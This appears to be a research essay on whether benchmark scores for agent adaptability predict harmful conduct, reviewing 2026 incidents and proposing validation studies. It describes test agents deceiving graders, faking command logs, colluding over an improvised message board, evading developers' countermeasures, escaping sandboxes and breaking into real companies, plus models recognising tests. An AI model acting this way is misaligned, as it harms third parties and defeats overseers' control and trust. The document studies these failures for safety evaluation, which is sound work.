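Tests help judge dangerous autonomy only if they predict what agents do in real systems. The closest evidence comes from reports of incidents where an agent broke into something or did other harm, and from studies of agents doing ordinary work. Several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 began as AI companies' own tests, during which agents reached other people's systems.

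### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about the attack in August. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

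The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The instructions ruled out any other approach. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access, though it could install software from a repository inside OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

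Many of the tasks were impossible because the named vulnerability gives no access to the flag. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30% to 40%, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved in OpenAI's tests. Agents with these tasks also faced an imagined obstacle, because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. Within hours, they could calculate the flag for any task. According to METR, OpenAI had installed no such grader, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected.

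One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same software repository, and left a note there asking them for ideas. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them joined this improvised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

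The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. When one agent found a way further into the company's systems, hundreds stopped what they were doing to help, and about 700 took part in all. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. If METR is right, an adviser might have ended the attack by telling the agents the truth about the grader, but this would not have stopped agents that simply wanted the answers.

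Agents' use of the message board was strongly linked to obstacles. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. Part of this difference arises because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

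### New adaptation or old habits

The agents were trying to find a general way to deceive the grader. They noticed that their plan had failed, correctly diagnosed why, and changed course many times, but METR never saw them find one.

The events of the preceding week are better evidence of adaptation, because OpenAI was trying to stop the agents. In late June, agents used the same repository to exchange messages and gained administrator access to it. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and restarted with a clean copy. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way to exchange messages, and they soon reached the internet through another previously unknown vulnerability.

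However, these obstacles may have been somewhat familiar to the agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and that an unintended message board and a route to the internet were available during part of this training.

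OpenAI's review of earlier training runs found several agents that had responded similarly to blocked tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't reach. It tried to get out through the software repository and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether another agent had it. In a third case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Training rewarded it for this, which makes a model more likely to do the same again. Such attempts became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

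So the agents in July may have been using a method they had already practised on a new version of a familiar problem. A developer could have learned something about this just from the training records, by checking what agents did when a task was accidentally impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

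Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the agents METR quotes did little in response. One considered creating a new credential for another service but decided to wait, another took the error for an overloaded server, and a third told the rest that the access no longer worked. This is weak evidence that agents give up when somebody resists, because most of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running a day earlier for reasons METR could not determine.

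### How many agents were willing to attack

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. The table puts the number launched at 20,000, the lowest figure that fits METR's "tens of thousands".

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
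| Agents already on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

Most agents in the first row never found the board, so that row is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had. The last row is the best guide to propensity because all the agents in it had the opportunity. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group.

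The 533 agents did not decide independently, though. They shared discoveries, assigned each other work and sometimes pressured each other, so one persuasive message could have influenced hundreds of them. Some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, but METR did not investigate this.

The figure also applies only to models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT. This result is OpenAI's own and covers one benchmark, but it suggests that the attack is better evidence of what the models can do than of how often a customer's agent would do it.

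### What METR could not establish

OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate, and METR looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. This left out the training incidents in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. METR also did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR considers questions like these part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

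The records are also incomplete and sometimes false. METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of commands or their output. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

METR had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it lied. METR also could not run experiments on the main research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, more so than METR's account of why the agents acted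 as they did.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six were exercises in which Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a flag. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

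| Model | Runs | What led the agent to a real target | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It had difficulty reaching the simulated company, which shared its name with a real one | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It saw an opportunity to plant malicious software in a public software registry | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
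| Internal research model | 1 | It could not reach the simulated target and scanned about 9,000 others | Stopped |

These breaches needed much less adaptation than the attack on Hugging Face, because no agent had to break out of its environment and the targets had basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Still, five of the six runs went wrong after the agent failed to reach its intended target, and the agent would have harmed nobody in those runs if it had reported the failure and stopped.

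Mythos 5 met a series of obstacles while carrying out its plan, though nothing had blocked it when it chose that plan. Registering an account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, which cost money. After failing to get a number or the money for one, it went back and found an email provider that didn't require one. It recovered competently from these ordinary obstacles, and malicious software ended up running on 15 real systems.

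Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best but acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and the evidence that the target was real may have been much clearer in some scenarios than in others. Later evidence on Mythos 5 is consistent with its conduct here. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5's attack on a public software project during AISI's July test and found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack. The model persisted even when told that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people.

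### Government portals and exposed passwords

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed restrictions. OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company did not notify the government until September, and later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

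Cases in India seem to have depended more on access that had been left open. In October, the government's computer emergency team said that AI agents doing research and evaluations had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached business records of Indian organisations. The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that the agents got in with exposed credentials and connection settings, found for instance in public code. One enterprise had stored its passwords in plain text. An agent needs little adaptability to use a password it has come across, though it may have gone looking because something else had failed.

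The Associated Press reported another case, in which the agent met no obstacle. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming it might have information.

The incidents have also spread beyond the large AI companies. WorkOS, which sells software tools to developers, found in late October that somebody had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A security researcher then came forward and said their test agent had escaped its isolated environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that WorkOS identified four security gaps that had let the agent in. The gaps suggest that getting into WorkOS was fairly easy, but they don't show how hard it was for the agent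 to leave its test environment.

Together, these cases fit the idea that obstacles push agents toward unauthorised actions better than they fit the idea that harm requires great adaptability. Only the attack on Hugging Face clearly required agents to keep finding new ways past working defences over a long period, and it was also the case in which they got furthest.

### Agents at ordinary work

Most agents spend their time on routine jobs, and usage records show how closely people supervise them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A typical turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

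Experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step in advance to watching for trouble. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

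Fewer interventions could mean that the agent recovered from more obstacles by itself, that the staff wrote clearer instructions, or that they paid less attention. A long turn is also ambiguous, because the agent may be working around a problem, repeating a failed command, or doing a large job in which nothing goes wrong.

Paid work gives a clearer measure of results. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The freelancers had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project. The best agent, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of projects. Common problems were poor quality, missing parts and files that wouldn't open. An agent that hands over a broken file has failed to notice an obstacle, but poor quality may have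 nothing to do with obstacles. The result is also about a year old, and agents' abilities change quickly.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. In this experiment, called *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to end discounts but was offering them again within days. It had noticed and diagnosed the problem and revised its plan, but it didn't keep to the revision, a failure that few short tests would detect.

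A second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The improvement therefore came partly from the harness.

### What the records leave out

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs without an incident. If two models each caused five incidents, one in 1,000 runs and the other in 100,000, their incident rates differ by a factor of 100. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving a total, with six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. This percentage isn't a rate of unsafe recovery, because many of those runs may have met no obstacle, and any that did may have had no route to a real system.

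Companies also choose what to disclose. Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12% (about seven) gave the exact model and version. For the rest, nobody outside the company could reliably match the incident to the agent's test scores.

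Incidents can be disclosed only if someone detects them, and detection has mostly been left to the developers. None of the affected Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report. Agents will therefore appear more dangerous if their developer searches its records thoroughly, and safer if they are good at hiding what they did.

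Failed attempts are even less likely to become public. In September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were. Because successful break-ins are easier to find and more newsworthy, most agents in the incident records will have got past their obstacles. Comparing those agents with each other can't show how many less adaptable ones tried the same things and got stuck.

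## How a measure could be validated

Incident records alone can't show whether an earlier test score would have predicted what agents did. Most methods psychologists use to validate tests for job applicants would also work for tests of AI agents.

### Whether the tasks cover the ability

Content validity is how well a test's tasks cover what the test is supposed to measure. Experts usually judge it by listing the parts of the ability and comparing the tasks with the list. For adaptability, the list would include all four stages, from noticing an obstacle to completing the task, and different kinds of obstacle, such as accidental and deliberate ones. Static puzzles cover only part of diagnosis. AGNI's changed environments cover all four stages but contain no obstacle at which the agent should stop.

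The tasks must also require the ability being measured. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks. Seven failed its standard for task validity, which requires that success depend on the intended ability, and seven failed its standard for outcome validity, which requires that the grader accept only correct work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, offers a checklist for avoiding such problems.

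Flaws like these are one reason *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) considers ranking agents on a benchmark more defensible than estimating their absolute capability. A measure that only ranked models correctly by risk would still help developers decide which need the most supervision.

### Separating the ability from the format

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability being tested rather than something else, such as familiarity with the format. Researchers can't measure an ability directly, so they check which scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard requirements to language models. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

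Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. The invented example below has two traits, abstraction and adaptability, and two methods, grid games and command-line tasks. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test's scores are.

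| | Abstraction, grids | Adaptability, grids | Abstraction, command line | Adaptability, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, grids | (0.90) | | | |
| Adaptability, grids | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
| Abstraction, command line | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Adaptability, command line | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

The two tests of adaptability correlate at 0.60 and the two tests of abstraction at 0.65, which indicates good convergent validity. Both correlations are higher than those between tests that share only a method (0.50 and 0.55) and tests that share neither trait nor method (0.35). Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to correlate in the same pattern whatever the method, which researchers can check only with three or more traits.

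A test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48, so the scores gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait. An adaptability test would have the same problem if it correlated more strongly with general capability than with other adaptability tests.

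Existing tests fill only part of the matrix, because abstraction tests mostly use grids and adaptability tests mostly use command lines and other tools. A weak correlation between the two could mean that the abilities differ or only that the formats do. To fill the gaps, a tester could measure adaptability by changing a rule halfway through a grid game, and abstraction by showing a model a few files before and after an unknown conversion and asking for the rule, without letting it run anything. A questionnaire would be a poor additional method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' answers about themselves don't match their behaviour well.

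Format strongly affects how existing benchmarks correlate. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, none of them agentic, to test whether benchmarks correlate because they are meant to measure the same thing or because they share a format, such as multiple choice. Both mattered, but the coefficient for a shared format was about twice as large (0.275 compared with 0.138). Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated as strongly across the two groups as within them. A common measure of social bias correlated better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a label like "adaptability" is weak evidence of what a test measures.

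### Studies that compared scores with later results

Testing predictive validity requires an outcome measured outside the test, and few studies of agents have one, partly because the people who deploy agents seldom use benchmarks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the teams in 75% of its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on methods such as user feedback and monitoring.

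*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared improvements on benchmarks with improvements in users' ratings of a software agent, across several kinds of task. The correlation between the two kinds of improvement was 0.66 when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and −0.11 between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few kinds of task, but they don't support treating a benchmark gain as a gain for users.

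*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions. It cites a contest with 149 teams in which rankings on the public evaluation predicted rankings on the hidden one fairly well for planning (correlation 0.69, 20 teams) but not for execution (−0.13, 13 teams). The 95% interval for execution runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The hidden evaluation was itself a test rather than a real outcome, and Patel and colleagues have not yet run the study they propose.

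The best precedent is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which forecast how often ChatGPT models would misbehave. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts and did not look at the real rates until the forecasts were final.

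Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better when rates changed. For changes of at least 1.5 times where OpenAI also had a conventional test, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases and the conventional test in 54%, which is close to chance.

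The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

None of these studies compares how well adaptability scores and abstraction scores predict harmful conduct, so the main question remains open.

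### What a score adds to general capability

Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a forecast that already uses other information. In personnel selection, mental ability tests correlate with job performance at 0.51, and adding a sample of the work itself raises the combined correlation to 0.63, according to figures quoted by Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*. They give a formula for the part of a measure's correlation with the outcome that the other information doesn't already provide:

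added correlation = (*r*(*YA*) − *r*(*YG*) × *r*(*AG*)) ÷ √(1 − *r*(*AG*)²)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *A* the new measure and *G* general capability. Suppose general capability correlates with harmful conduct at 0.5, and adaptability and puzzle scores each correlate with general capability at 0.8.

| | Correlation with outcome | Added correlation | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability score | 0.60 | 0.33 | 11% |
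| Puzzle score | 0.45 | 0.08 | 1% |

The two measures look similar in the first column, but only the adaptability score adds much to the forecast. As a rough guide, Hunsley and Meyer suggest that 0.15 to 0.20 is a reasonable contribution from a third predictor. They warn that a measure can appear to add something just because it is less noisy than the measures already in the forecast.

One test of this kind on agents found almost no improvement in prediction. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) added a separate set of held-out probes to a forecast based on benchmark scores and task features, which raised the share of variation explained from 15.2% to 15.4%. The test covered only six models and gave no margins of error, so it can't rule out a useful gain.

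### A study of adaptability and harmful conduct

A convincing study would score models before release, commit to forecasts, and then observe what the models do.

1. **Score the models.** Testers run each model on an abstraction benchmark, a general capability index and every candidate measure of adaptability, with the same harness and limits throughout.
2. **Register the forecasts.** Researchers publish a forecast for each model, the grading rules and the equation behind the forecasts. They include a simple rival forecast, such as the previous model's rate.
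3. **Run contained trials.** A separate team builds realistic systems with no route to the outside world. Some obstacles are accidental and have a permitted way round. Others come from a defender who responds to what the agent does. The agent has permission to get past the defender in half the trials but not in the other half, which separates ability from propensity.
4. **Check deployment.** After release, auditors examine a random sample of logged jobs and count unsanctioned actions per obstacle met.
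5. **Compare.** Researchers score the registered forecasts against both sets of results.

The trials should cover several kinds of work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found that models that never failed on refunds or patient-record tickets often failed on confidential fields, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the reverse. Researchers should also fix the grading rules in advance. In that study, changing the rules after a first version of the results raised Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%. Graders should not know the models' scores, since a grader who expects violations from a model may find more of them.

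Auditors should record whether an agent began an unauthorised course of action, whether it continued after something blocked it, and whether it completed it. If the argument for adaptability is right, an adaptability score should mainly predict whether agents that begin such a course will complete it despite obstacles. A score that predicted only which agents begin would measure propensity rather than adaptability.

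The equation for the chance *p* that a run contains the outcome could be

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*·*G* + *c*·*P* + *d*·*A* + *f* + *s*

where *G* is general capability, *P* the puzzle score and *A* the adaptability score. The term *f* is an adjustment for the model's family and *s* one for the scenario. If *A* is in standard deviations, a *d* of 0.7 means that one standard deviation more adaptability doubles the odds, which would raise a 4% rate to nearly 8%.

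To test whether adaptability adds anything to the other two scores, researchers would fit the equation with and without *d*·*A* and compare how well each version forecasts new models' results. They would also compare a version with only *G* and *A* to one with only *G* and *P* to see whether adaptability forecasts better than abstraction.

Williams and colleagues score forecasts by how improbable they make the actual results. For *k* outcomes in *n* runs, the penalty is

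−(*k* × log *p* + (*n* − *k*) × log(1 − *p*)) ÷ *n*

If 44 of 550 runs contain an unsanctioned action, a forecast of 8% gets a penalty of 0.279, which is better than the 0.295 for a forecast of 4%.

### Models from the same family

The term *f* in the equation allows for similarities between models from the same developer. To test the forecasts, researchers should leave out one whole family at a time, fit the equation to the rest, and forecast the family they left out. To estimate margins of error, they can resample whole families instead of single models, as Desai and colleagues do with their 31 families.

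Similarities between models from the same developer can greatly reduce the information a study provides. Suppose a study tests 30 models, five from each of six developers, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.6 both in their scores and in what the equation leaves unexplained. The 30 models then provide about as much information as 30 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 12, independent models. With two other predictors in the equation, that is enough to detect only a very strong partial correlation, of nearly 0.8. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 would take about 31 independent models, so the study would have to include many developers or continue over several years of releases.

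### How many runs each model needs

Suppose one model takes an unsanctioned action in 8% of runs, about the share in AISI's July test, and another does so in 4%. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. The number of runs per model is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

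The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

This assumes independent runs and a perfect grader, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If testers run 55 scenarios ten times each and results within a scenario correlate at 0.3, they could need up to 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many runs, or about 2,000. Giving both models the same scenarios would reduce that number somewhat.

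Graders also miss some cases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) built a detector for inflated scores that caught 29 of 38 cases in which an agent had copied its answer from a source. A grader that misses the same share of unsanctioned actions, and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, would give measured rates of about 7% and 4%. Telling these two rates apart takes about 900 runs per model instead of 550.

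### Rare outcomes

The rates would probably be much lower in deployment than in the trials. Distinguishing a rate of 0.08% from one of 0.04% takes about 59,000 runs per model. Hunsley and Meyer report that even a valid test usually adds very little to the forecast when an event is very rare.

Testers can sample risky situations more heavily and correct for it afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose that in 1% of jobs the agent's login is blocked and somebody else's password is within reach. The agent uses the password in 5% of these jobs and does something comparable in 0.01% of the others, so its overall rate is about 0.06%. A random sample of 2,000 jobs would contain about one case. A sample of 1,000 jobs of each kind would contain about 50, and testers could estimate the overall rate by weighting the two results by 1% and 99%.

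This works only if testers know which situations are risky. They can also count more common warning signs, such as failed attempts, but would then have to show that these signs predict the serious cases.

### Safeguards that hide ability

Filters may keep a deployed model from causing harm often, however adaptable it is. If developers put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, the correlation between adaptability and harm in deployment could even reverse. Suppose a very adaptable agent would overstep in 10% of risky jobs but a filter stops 95% of these attempts, while a less adaptable agent would overstep in 2% and its filter stops half. The first agent would then succeed in overstepping in 0.5% of risky jobs and the second in 1%, so the more adaptable agent would look safer.

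Researchers should therefore run the contained trials with and without the safeguards and ask developers for counts of blocked attempts. The trials without safeguards show how well the score reflects the agent's own behavior, and the deployment figures show how much risk remains for the public with the safeguards in place.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, low rates in the trials will be misleading. This probably matters more for measuring propensity than ability, since an agent with permission to get past a defender has less reason to hold back.

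Models can easily recognise a test at present. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the records of its own runs and asked whether each was a test. It identified at least 98.9% of runs from every conventional evaluation they tried as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In their alignment tests, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In simulations based on real conversations, all their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

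The best reply is therefore to build trials from real work. For internal coding jobs, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation and a copy of the code. Another model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the imitating model did not have these aids. The imitating model also reproduced tool failures from the original job, which they consider important because unexpected failures often lead to misconduct.

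This method needs private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outside researchers could use public conversations instead. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, public data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Simulating a single turn also provides little evidence about a course of action that takes days. The contained trials are still necessary for that, and testers should report how often agents voiced suspicion and whether the forecasts still hold in the runs where they voiced none.

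### Developers who train on the measure

Once a score matters, developers have a reason to raise it. Singh and colleagues showed that training on changed environments improves results on similar environments much more than on tasks from a different source. The separate team should therefore design new obstacles after each model is final and keep them secret until the trials end.

Researchers can also check whether the score still measures the same ability after the measure becomes public. They would fit the equation to models released before then and apply it to later ones. If it forecasts 12% for several new models and the actual results are all near 4%, the score has probably risen without an increase in the underlying ability. If the forecasts still hold, the training has made the models more adaptable, and possibly more dangerous. Desai and colleagues similarly analysed models from before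 and after October 2024 separately, and their main findings held in both groups.

A developer might also respond to a high score by adding safeguards. The forecast would then fail because the developer had acted on it, so researchers should record such changes and rely on the trials without safeguards.

### Where the candidate measures stand

| Measure | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Static abstraction puzzles | Exact scoring, results for many models | Any obstacle during the task, room at the top of the scale |
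| Injected faults | Known causes, a recovery rate per fault | Unfamiliar faults, a defender, agreement between tests |
| Changed environments | Matched pairs of tasks, all four stages of adapting | Obstacles where stopping is right, many models, builders independent of the models tested |
| Held-out and searched environments | Protection against training on the test, weak spots confirmed by reruns | Obstacles in many of the tasks, natural frequencies |
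| Unfamiliar interactive worlds | Exploration, little help from memory, results for many models | Rules that change after a plan has worked, scores that don't depend on the harness |
| Long tasks | Realistic work, a human yardstick | A separation of recovery from avoiding trouble |
| Unsafe-recovery experiments | Conduct closest to the harmful outcome, counts of attempts | Permitted ways round most obstacles, agreed grading rules |
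| Records from real systems | The outcome itself | Totals of runs without incident, failed attempts, equal conditions |

Every measure in the table except the records also lacks a test of whether it forecasts harmful conduct better than general capability does. Researchers could start without waiting for new releases by running the contained trials on models that already have scores on several of these measures. Like the study of military personnel by Pulakos and colleagues, this would show only whether scores and conduct are correlated at one point in time. But it would cost much less than the full study, and a measure that failed this test would not be worth following through several years of releases.
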